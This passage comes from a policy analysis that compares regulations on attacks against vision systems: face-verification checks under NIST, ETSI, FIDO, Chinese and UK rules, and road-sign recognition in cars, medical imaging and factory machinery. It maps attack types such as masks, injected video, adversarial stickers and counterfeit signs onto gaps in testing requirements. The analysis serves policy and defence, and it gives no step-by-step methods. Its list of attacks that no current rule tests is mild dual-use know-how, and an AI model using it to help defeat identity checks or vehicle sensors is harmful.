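When a criminal uses a forged document with their own photograph, NIST's limit on forged documents applies, which allows one in ten to pass. The median system in the Homeland Security tests accepted about 13% of physical fake cards, so it would have exceeded that limit for those cards. Its rate could be even higher under NIST's definition, which excludes documents that the software failed to process.

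NIST allows a service to search earlier applicants for the same face if it first assesses the privacy risk, but does not require the search. A person must review any match before the service can refuse the applicant, because twins and lookalikes also produce matches.

For a database of 100,000 people, the limit of one false positive in 1,000 searches requires an FMR of about 1 in 100 million, according to the formula in the opening section. That is 10,000 times stricter than the limit for verification. The test must use a database at least 90% as large as the one in use or planned, so a supplier can't pass with a small collection and then apply the same threshold to millions of people.

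### What NIST requires against injected video

The guidelines have a separate section on injected and forged media. It applies to every remote identity check, including video calls with a member of staff. The strict requirements are:

- The provider must use technical controls to increase confidence that the pictures come from a real camera, for example by looking for a false camera or a modified phone.
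- It must examine all submitted media for signs of forgery.
- It must test its image analysis on available forgeries and genuine media, record the error rates and give the miss rates to the organisations that rely on the identity check, if they ask.
- It must exchange data only over protected channels.

The rules only recommend stronger proof that a camera is genuine, such as authentication of the sensor itself, so a provider can comply and still accept some fake cameras.

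For video calls, staff must learn to recognise signs of manipulation, such as delays and inconsistent skin tones. They must also make unpredictable requests, for instance asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face. A live face swap may fail visibly when something covers part of the face, though the guidelines do not cover how often this works.

None of these requirements sets a minimum score. A provider that misses half of the forgeries in its own test can meet the testing requirement if it records that result and discloses it on request. The agency relying on the check can then reject the product, but the public may never see the result, because the duty to publish covers biometric results but not miss rates for forgeries. NIST acknowledges that even PAD and live document capture cannot stop every attack of this kind.

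The section on biometrics requires independent tests of "attack detection algorithms" but doesn't define the term. That phrase could include software that detects injected faces, but the section on injection doesn't mention outside testers.

Private assessors may make these requirements more specific. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has turned the new guidelines into criteria that assessors can check. Kantara published the criteria for identity proofing in March 2026. If assessors interpret the injection requirements strictly, certification could provide more assurance than the guidelines' wording suggests.

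### European identity proofing for electronic signatures

The EU has a more specific rule for qualified trust service providers, companies that issue, among other things, the certificates behind electronic signatures with the same legal effect as handwritten ones. The eIDAS Regulation requires them to verify the identity of anyone who receives such a certificate. ETSI TS 119 461, a specification from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, describes how to do this in person or remotely.

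The specification is voluntary on its own. It gained legal weight when the Commission named the February 2025 version as a reference standard for these identity checks in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566. Accredited auditors examine qualified providers at least every two years, and national supervisory bodies can withdraw a provider's qualified status.

The 2025 version treats injection as a separate threat from masks and prints. It refers to ISO/IEC 30107-3 for testing presentation attack detection and to the European specification CEN/TS 18099 for testing injection attack detection. Companies that issue signature certificates therefore have a recognised test for injected video, although it does not give a success rate. Neither Article 15 nor the NIST guidelines provide such a test.

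Whether the rule applies depends on the service the software is used for. A bank that uses the same product to open ordinary accounts does not become subject to eIDAS by doing so. Two customers could therefore go through identical face checks on identical phones when only one of those checks is backed by an audited attack test.

### FIDO's private certificates

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for logging in without passwords, certifies biometric products against its own requirements. Approved laboratories carry out the tests. No law requires suppliers to take part, but a buyer can make the certificate a condition of purchase.

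Biometric Update reports that version 5.0 of FIDO's requirements for face verification brings them closer to NIST's guidelines. FIDO has increased the number of participants in its Level 2 tests and lowered the permitted rates of false acceptance and false rejection. Stephanie Schuckers, who presented the changes at a FIDO conference in 2026, said the alignment is mutually beneficial because the guidelines require independent testing and FIDO certification can meet that requirement.

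A certification scheme can add much of the detail missing from NIST's limit, as a related set of requirements from the FIDO Alliance shows. According to their change log, the alliance raised the number of people in PAD tests from 4 to 10 in an early revision. In October 2017 it limited attempts to five and added a table for the "rule of 3", a shortcut for judging tests without errors. If a system makes no errors in N independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For a limit of 7%, the rule requires 43 error-free trials, close to the exact answer of 42.

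A private scheme can change these details faster than a legislature can. But suppliers pay for certification and belong to the organisation that sets the requirements, so they have a reason to oppose tests that many products would fail. The move towards NIST's stricter limits suggests that outside rules can counter that incentive.

### China's measures on facial recognition

China's rules cover a much wider range of organisations. The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security issued the *Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology* in March 2025, effective 1 June. The measures apply to organisations that use the technology to process face data in China, including for verification, but not to research or algorithm training.

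Most of the measures protect people from excessive collection. An organisation must assess the effects on privacy before it uses the technology, and must register with the provincial authorities once it stores facial data on 100,000 people. It must also secure its system, for example with encryption, access control and intrusion detection.

These precautions protect stored faces from theft, which matters because criminals can use a stolen photograph in an attack, as in the Shanghai tax fraud. But the precautions set no limit for attacks with masks or injected video, and encrypting a database would not stop a criminal who already has the victim's picture.

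One provision bars organisations from making facial recognition the only way to verify someone if another method would achieve the same purpose. This could reduce the damage from a weak face check, and it lets customers who distrust the technology use something else. The provision does not require a second check for everyone, so a criminal can still choose the face check if it is the easiest to defeat.

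### The UK's test for age checks

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks. Ofcom judges these checks by four criteria: technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Robustness means the method works in real conditions and not only in a laboratory. Ofcom also expects providers to counter workarounds that children can easily use and are likely to try.

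It is better to test age checks against attacks their users would plausibly attempt than against those of professional fraudsters. The game character that fooled Discord's age check is a clear example, since it needed only a screen and a popular game. A carefully made silicone mask is a less obvious example, because few children could get one.

Ofcom sets no maximum rate for successful attacks and does not require a laboratory certificate. Providers assess their own checks, and Ofcom can investigate and impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. A provider that has never measured how often its check accepts a face on a screen would struggle to defend itself, but two providers with very different results could both claim that their checks are highly effective.

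The EU's AI Act does not classify facial age estimation as high-risk, so Article 15 does not apply to it, but the UK has a robustness test specifically for this software.

### How the rules match the evidence

The next table compares the rules with the attacks in the earlier sections. "Specific test" means that a rule sets an error limit or refers to a standard for testing that attack.

| Attack | Rules with a specific test | Rules with a general duty |
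|---|---|---|
| Prints, screens and masks used for impersonation | NIST, ETSI, FIDO | AI Act (if it covers the system), UK age checks |
| Disguises used to avoid a watchlist | None | AI Act |
| Injected video | ETSI | NIST, AI Act (if it covers the system) |
| Adversarial examples and poisoning | None | AI Act |
| Morph in a genuine passport | None | None that names it |
| Willing account holders and hired "actors" | None | None that names it |

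Rules are most specific about prints and masks used for impersonation, and independent tests are also most developed for these attacks. Even these rules are narrow in scope. For example, Article 15, NIST's limit and the eIDAS rule do not cover a bank in the EU that verifies its customers' faces, unless another law or a contract requires the bank to follow one of them.

The AI Act covers watchlist systems, where evasion matters most because the people listed want to avoid recognition. Yet none of these rules includes a numerical test for evasion. The IAPAR measures only how often people are accepted as somebody else. In NIST's comparison, good results against impersonation did not reliably carry over to evasion, so a provider can't use a good IAPAR as evidence that its watchlist camera resists disguises.

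Similarly, the rule that names adversarial examples gives no test for them, while the rules with specific tests concentrate on prints, masks and video. A laboratory could include printed glasses in a test for NIST's 7% limit, but the guidelines do not require it to. This gap is less urgent than one might expect from the number of research papers, because none of the reported frauds involved a computed pattern.

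A service can meet NIST's requirements on documents, presentation attack detection and matching, yet still accept the wrong person if the passport photo is a morph. The main defence is supervised photography at the passport office, but rules for online identity checks do not govern that.

Technical limits also do not help when the real account holder takes part in the fraud. Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties", which does not obviously describe a person who sells access to his own bank account. Banks would have to detect these cases from how money moves.

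### Fixed limits or flexible duties

Supporters of fixed limits can point to the Homeland Security tests, which found large differences between products that a buyer could not have known about without comparative results. A legal limit with an independent test would probably have kept the worst products out. It also gives buyers a figure to put in a contract and lets authorities act before anyone suffers a loss.

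The failed defences against adversarial examples support the same side. Their developers' own tests were unreliable. If a duty to take "appropriate" measures lets each provider choose which attack to test against, even an honest provider's results may be just as unreliable.

One argument against fixed limits is that the right number depends on the service. NIST lowered its limit on the share of attacks that succeed from 15% in a draft to 7% in the final text. If a service faces 100 independent attacks a year, the first limit permits up to 15 successes on average and the second up to seven. Seven might be tolerable for a service that books appointments, but not for one that pays out large benefits. NIST nevertheless applies the same limit to remote biometric checks at its lower and middle levels of assurance.

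A fixed limit also covers only the attacks in the test. Suppliers will improve their products against those attacks first, and criminals can look for others. For injected video, even an accurately measured attack success rate can understate the risk, because attackers can automate a method that works. Flexible duties deal with new attacks better because they oblige a provider to respond to a new method before a standard covers it.

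Laboratories can repeat tests with prints and masks, and the results separate good products from bad ones. A numerical limit for these attacks is therefore justified if the rule also specifies which attacks to test and limits how often the system rejects genuine users. For adversarial examples, a single number would be premature, because any fixed set of attacks soon becomes easier to withstand than a real attacker who adapts. A duty to let independent experts design their own attack would be harder to satisfy with a weak test, and the missing European standard could still add it to Article 15.

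## Rules for cars, medical devices and other safety-relevant vision

Two kinds of rules could apply when somebody alters a road sign to fool a car. Cybersecurity rules require the manufacturer to protect the car against deliberate attacks, while safety rules require it to make sure the car behaves acceptably when its camera or software makes an error. An altered sign can fall outside both, because the attacker causes the error on purpose but without accessing any computer.

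The main UN cybersecurity rule for cars doesn't mention altered signs, although its general duties are broad enough to include them. US guidance on medical devices lists adversarial examples as a threat, and EU machinery law covers malicious attempts by outsiders. None of them sets a specific test for adversarial examples or a maximum success rate for attacks.

### How an altered sign falls between the rules

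Car makers use several international standards for different parts of this work. The four standards in the table are on the reading list of a UN expert group on AI. The list appears on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules.

| Standard | What it deals with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A camera cable breaks |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Limits of a system that works as designed | Low sun hides a sign from the camera |
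| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cyberattacks | An intruder sends false commands to the brakes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors in AI components | A model misreads a sign that was missing from its training pictures |

A stop sign with stickers doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows. ISO 26262 offers little help because nothing in the car is broken. ISO 21448 describes the technical problem well, since the camera and software work as designed but the design can't handle the sign. However, its scope excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attackers, but its subject is the car's own electronic systems, and engineers naturally start by asking how somebody could get into them. A company's safety and security teams can therefore each treat the sign as the other's problem, the safety team because it is an attack and the security team because it is a recognition error.

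ISO/SAE 21434 could cover the sign attack if the security team listed it as a threat. Under the standard, engineers rate how much harm an attack could do and how easy it would be. They judge ease by the time, expertise, equipment, opportunity and knowledge of the car that the attack requires. A counterfeit speed-limit sign needs little more than a printer and a ladder, so it would rate as very easy. Stickers computed to fool one manufacturer's model need more skill and would rate as harder. Engineers would therefore look at the crude attack first, which is sensible given how criminals have attacked face checks.

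ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on developing the model itself, including its training data and the evidence that the model is safe enough. Better training data can reduce errors on dirty or unusual road signs, but it doesn't guarantee resistance to an attacker who looks for the remaining errors.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

In Europe and many other countries, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets the cybersecurity conditions for this approval. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the negotiations on international vehicle rules. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a page from VicOne, which supplies car security products, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

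The procedure has five main steps:

1. The manufacturer shows that it has a system for managing cybersecurity during development, production and the years after production ends. The certificate for this system lasts up to three years.
2. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer carries out an "exhaustive" risk assessment. It must consider every threat listed in an annex and any other relevant risk.
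3. It adds proportionate protection and tests whether the protection works.
4. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle.
5. The manufacturer then watches for new attacks and reports to the authority at least once a year.

#### Whether the threat list covers a false sign

The annex has about 30 headings, most about topics such as software updates, stolen data and false messages. None mentions road signs, cameras or AI, though three entries come close.

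One entry covers spoofing through false messages, for instance from other vehicles or satellite navigation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a proposal in 2023 to improve the examples of spoofing, but the entry still covers only messages. Another entry lists interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", under a heading about the vehicle's connections to the outside.

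The closest entry covers manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to cause a false reading from a gearbox sensor. Like a sticker on a sign, the magnet changes what the sensor picks up without altering the software. A manufacturer could reply that the magnet acts on a part of the car, whereas the sign stands beside the road.

The regulation's definitions leave the matter open. They describe cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A camera is an electronic component, but the text never defines what makes a threat "cyber". The broader reading seems better, because the duty to assess "any other relevant risk" would mean little if manufacturers could ignore a published attack. However, the regulation expressly requires authorities to refuse approval if a manufacturer has not considered the listed threats. An authority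 would find it harder to refuse approval over a threat the list does not clearly include.

For manipulated hardware and sensors, the annex requires measures against unauthorised access, but these don't stop anyone from putting up a false sign. If a listed measure is not sufficient, the manufacturer must find another. A different table in the annex suggests that comparing data from several sources "could" help against manipulated sensor data, but the regulation does not make this redundancy compulsory.

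The authority's own tests may not expose an omission either. They focus on the risks the manufacturer rated as high, though they can cover others. If the manufacturer left altered signs out of its assessment, the authority would have no documented measure against them to test.

Regulation 155 cites the ISO standards only in a footnote, as examples of what the authority's staff should know. A manufacturer can follow the standards to support its case for approval, but the regulation does not require it to.

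### The UN regulation on automated driving

UN Regulation No. 185 covers vehicles that drive themselves. The UN forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object.

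A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and can decline if it gives its reasons in writing. Car makers in the United States therefore have no duty under the global text until it becomes national law.

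NHTSA is also rewriting its 2017 guidance on automated driving. A list of possible chapters reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) includes roadworks and testing methods but has no chapter on cybersecurity. The guidance is voluntary, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

#### A safety case instead of a fixed test

Under the new UN rules, manufacturers need an audited safety management system and must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News (2026). They show this in a safety case, a reasoned argument supported by evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese co-chair explains that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks.

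Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, adds that manufacturers must describe the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to operate, such as road types, weather and lighting. A manufacturer can exclude heavy snow because the vehicle can detect snow and stop, but altered signs would be hard to exclude this way because the danger comes from the alterations the vehicle fails to detect.

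Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers may choose how to establish this but must explain their method. A vehicle that drove past a stop sign with stickers on it would fall short of this standard, because a careful driver would recognise the sign and stop. The standard is less useful for a counterfeit sign that looks genuine, which would probably fool a careful driver too.

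#### Reporting an attack that breaks into nothing

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to change the list of cybersecurity problems that manufacturers should report. The list would include any threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the small computers that run a car's functions, but would no longer have a separate entry for manipulation of the automated driving system's control channel. A false road sign leaves every control unit intact, so a manufacturer might not report it as a threat to one.

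The authority could still learn of the incident another way because, as Sidley explains, manufacturers must investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences, whatever their cause. But an engineer who records that the vehicle "misread a sign" may never find out that somebody had altered the sign, so a series of attacks could look like unrelated recognition errors.

#### What the regulators have not settled

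The countries involved are already discussing changes. A British paper found that Regulation 185 lacks provisions for assessing some of its requirements. The Netherlands has proposed a management system for AI that would cover data, development and monitoring, without special AI tests for each product. This would let authorities examine how a company works, but a developer can follow a careful process and still test against the wrong attack, as the failed defences against adversarial examples show.

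Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from the camera image to the driving decision. These systems depend less on detailed maps, which lowers their cost but could also remove an independent check on what a sign says. Investigators may struggle to establish whether the model reacted to a sign at all, because they can see little of how it reached its decision. GlobalAutoRegs lists all three papers for meetings in October 2026.

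A separate UN group is writing a reference document on AI in vehicle safety systems because approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*. In June 2026, France supported keeping "adversarial input manipulation" in the draft's table of risks (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The group has asked for until June 2027 to finish (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI informal group status report to WP.29*). Even if the entry on input manipulation stays in, a reference document would not require anyone to run a test.

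### Why Article 15 does not apply directly to cars

The EU's AI Act regulates cars through existing vehicle law, so most of the Act, including the duty in Article 15 to protect against adversarial examples, does not apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI components that affect safety.

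Those rules include *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The European Commission amended it in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). A future amendment could require tests with altered signs. Until a vehicle rule requires such tests, an authority cannot reject a car only because it would have failed Article 15.

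### One false sign and the people responsible

Since July 2024, EU law has required all new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which alerts drivers who exceed the limit. If a car's camera read a false 80 km/h sign on a road with a limit of 50 km/h, a car that only gives alerts would not alert a driver doing 70. A car that adjusts its own speed might accelerate to 80, where its braking distance would be about 2.6 times as long as at 50, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

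A model that classifies a genuine-looking counterfeit sign as the sign it imitates is working correctly, so improving the model will not help. With an adversarial example, people still see a 50 sign, or graffiti, and the model has made a mistake that better training might prevent. A manufacturer that tested only for adversarial examples would miss counterfeit signs, which are the easier attack.

The table applies Regulation 155 to both, on the assumption that a false sign counts as a cyber threat.

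| Task | Who must do it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Foresee the false sign | The vehicle manufacturer | How seriously to rate the risk |
| Test the protection | The manufacturer, with sample tests by the authority | Which signs and attacks to try |
| Report attacks | The manufacturer, to the authority, at least once a year | How to recognise that an attack took place |
| Repair the weakness | The manufacturer, within a "reasonable timeframe" | How long that is |

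The manufacturer keeps these duties even if another company made the camera and its software. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, so they have to identify their suppliers' risks and pass security requirements on to those suppliers. This makes one company responsible to the authority, although that company may depend on a supplier that won't reveal how its model works.

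If the car also steers and controls its speed while the driver remains responsible, UN Regulation No. 171 can apply too. The manufacturer must demonstrate its safety management to the authority every three years and report annually on how the system performs, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A misread sign could therefore still enter official records if the security team doesn't count it as an attack.

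Recognising the attack is probably the hardest task. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to be able to detect attacks from vehicle data. If many cars read "80" where the map has "50", this may indicate an attack, but the road authority may also have changed the limit, so somebody has to check the sign. The road authority can remove the sign, but Regulation 155 places no duties on road authorities. It also doesn't require the manufacturer to tell owners or the public about an attack, so a driver may never learn that the car has a known weakness.

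### Medical images in the United States and the EU

Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set cybersecurity duties for medical devices since March 2023. It applies to a "cyber device", which contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A company that applies to sell one must:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale
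- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and provide updates
- list the software components in the device.

The section does not mention adversarial examples. Its general duty of security could cover them, but a company can provide the plan, the updates and the list without testing its own image classifier against attack.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (June 2025 version) recommends several kinds of security test, including penetration testing, in which experts try to break in, and fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed or unexpected data. Fuzz testing is unlikely to find an adversarial example, because an altered scan is a valid image file and the software gives the wrong diagnosis without any sign of error.

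The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices addresses the problem more directly, listing threats specific to AI such as data poisoning and "model evasion", its term for attacks with adversarial examples. The FDA asks companies to explain how their security tests address the risks to the model, and again mentions fuzz and penetration testing. A thorough company would include adversarial examples, but the draft doesn't specify which attack to test, how large a change to the input to allow, or what attack success rate is acceptable. FDA guidance is not binding, though a company that ignores it may have to answer more questions before it can sell its device.

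The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, with attention to information security, and to set minimum IT security measures, including protection against unauthorised access. It doesn't mention adversarial examples. Access control would not stop a clinic from altering its own patient's scan to get a payment, because the clinic has authorised access.

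Article 15 of the AI Act names adversarial examples. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this article directly to AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale, which includes most diagnostic imaging software. Under the Omnibus, it starts to apply to AI in such products on 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the same list as cars, which would leave protection against adversarial examples to future rules under medical device law.

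The US and the EU each have a text that names the attack, but neither text specifies what testing by a manufacturer would be good enough.

### Machines that use cameras to protect people

Some factory robots stop when a camera detects a person nearby. If a pattern on a worker's jacket hid him from the software, the robot might keep moving. The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, covers this kind of safety function and is due to apply from 20 January 2027.

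The regulation requires control systems to withstand outside influences where the risks call for it, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that create a hazard. This wording suits altered objects better than Regulation 155 does, because it doesn't depend on whether the threat is "cyber" or whether anyone accessed a computer. The manufacturer still has to judge which attempts are foreseeable. Covering a camera to keep a production line running is obviously foreseeable, but wearing a jacket with a computed pattern is less obviously so, despite published experiments with wearable patterns.

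An independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Manufacturers may dispute whether this includes a model that learns during development but stays fixed after sale. Most of the image classifiers described in earlier sections work this way, so the answer determines whether many vision-based safety functions are independently assessed before they reach a factory.

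### Attack tests or a second source of information

A rule could require manufacturers to test their vision systems with attacks, or it could require that no single misread image can cause a dangerous action. To guard against the false 80 sign, the car might compare the camera's reading with a map. EU law doesn't require this comparison, since intelligent speed assistance may take the limit from road signs, map data or both.

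Suppose a false sign fools the camera on 60% of approaches, and the map has the correct limit for 95% of roads. If the car accepts a higher limit only when both sources agree, the attack can succeed on at most 3% of approaches to randomly chosen roads (0.6 × 0.05). This check doesn't require knowing how the attacker made the sign, and it also protects against counterfeit signs that no adversarial test would reveal.

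However, an attacker can look for a road where the map is out of date rather than choose one at random, and there the success rate could return to 60%. The check would also affect genuine signs. If the speed limit were raised, the car would keep to the old limit until the map was updated.

It also matters whether an error raises or lowers the speed limit the car follows. At roadworks, the car should obey a new lower limit even if the map disagrees, so a designer might let either the camera or the map lower the speed. A false 30 sign beside a motorway could then slow the car dangerously. A rule that only required "two sources" would leave this choice to the manufacturer, so it should also require the manufacturer to show what the car does when the two disagree.

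Not every extra sensor is a useful check. If two cameras feed similar models, both models may make the same mistake, because adversarial examples often transfer between models. Radar can detect an obstacle that a camera misses, but it can't read the number on a sign. An attentive driver, if the car has one, is another check. But radiologists missed many of the altered mammograms described earlier, so a rule should not assume that a person will catch the software's mistakes.

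Attack tests can reveal weaknesses in functions that manufacturers consider safe, as the car park tests did with one car's stop-sign recognition. A laboratory that tried only the attack that looked strongest in earlier studies would have missed that weakness, so the value of a test depends heavily on the choice of attack. Tests with real signs are also slow.

Rules for cars should first require a check that limits what one false reading can do, then attack tests on the whole vehicle to see whether the check works. These tests should include counterfeit signs and places where the map is wrong. Rules for medical software should give attack tests more weight, because a laboratory can feed thousands of altered scans directly into the software at little cost, and a dishonest clinic could submit its images the same way. Scans are also harder to cross-check, because a patient may have no earlier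 image for comparison and a second model may share the first one's weaknesses.
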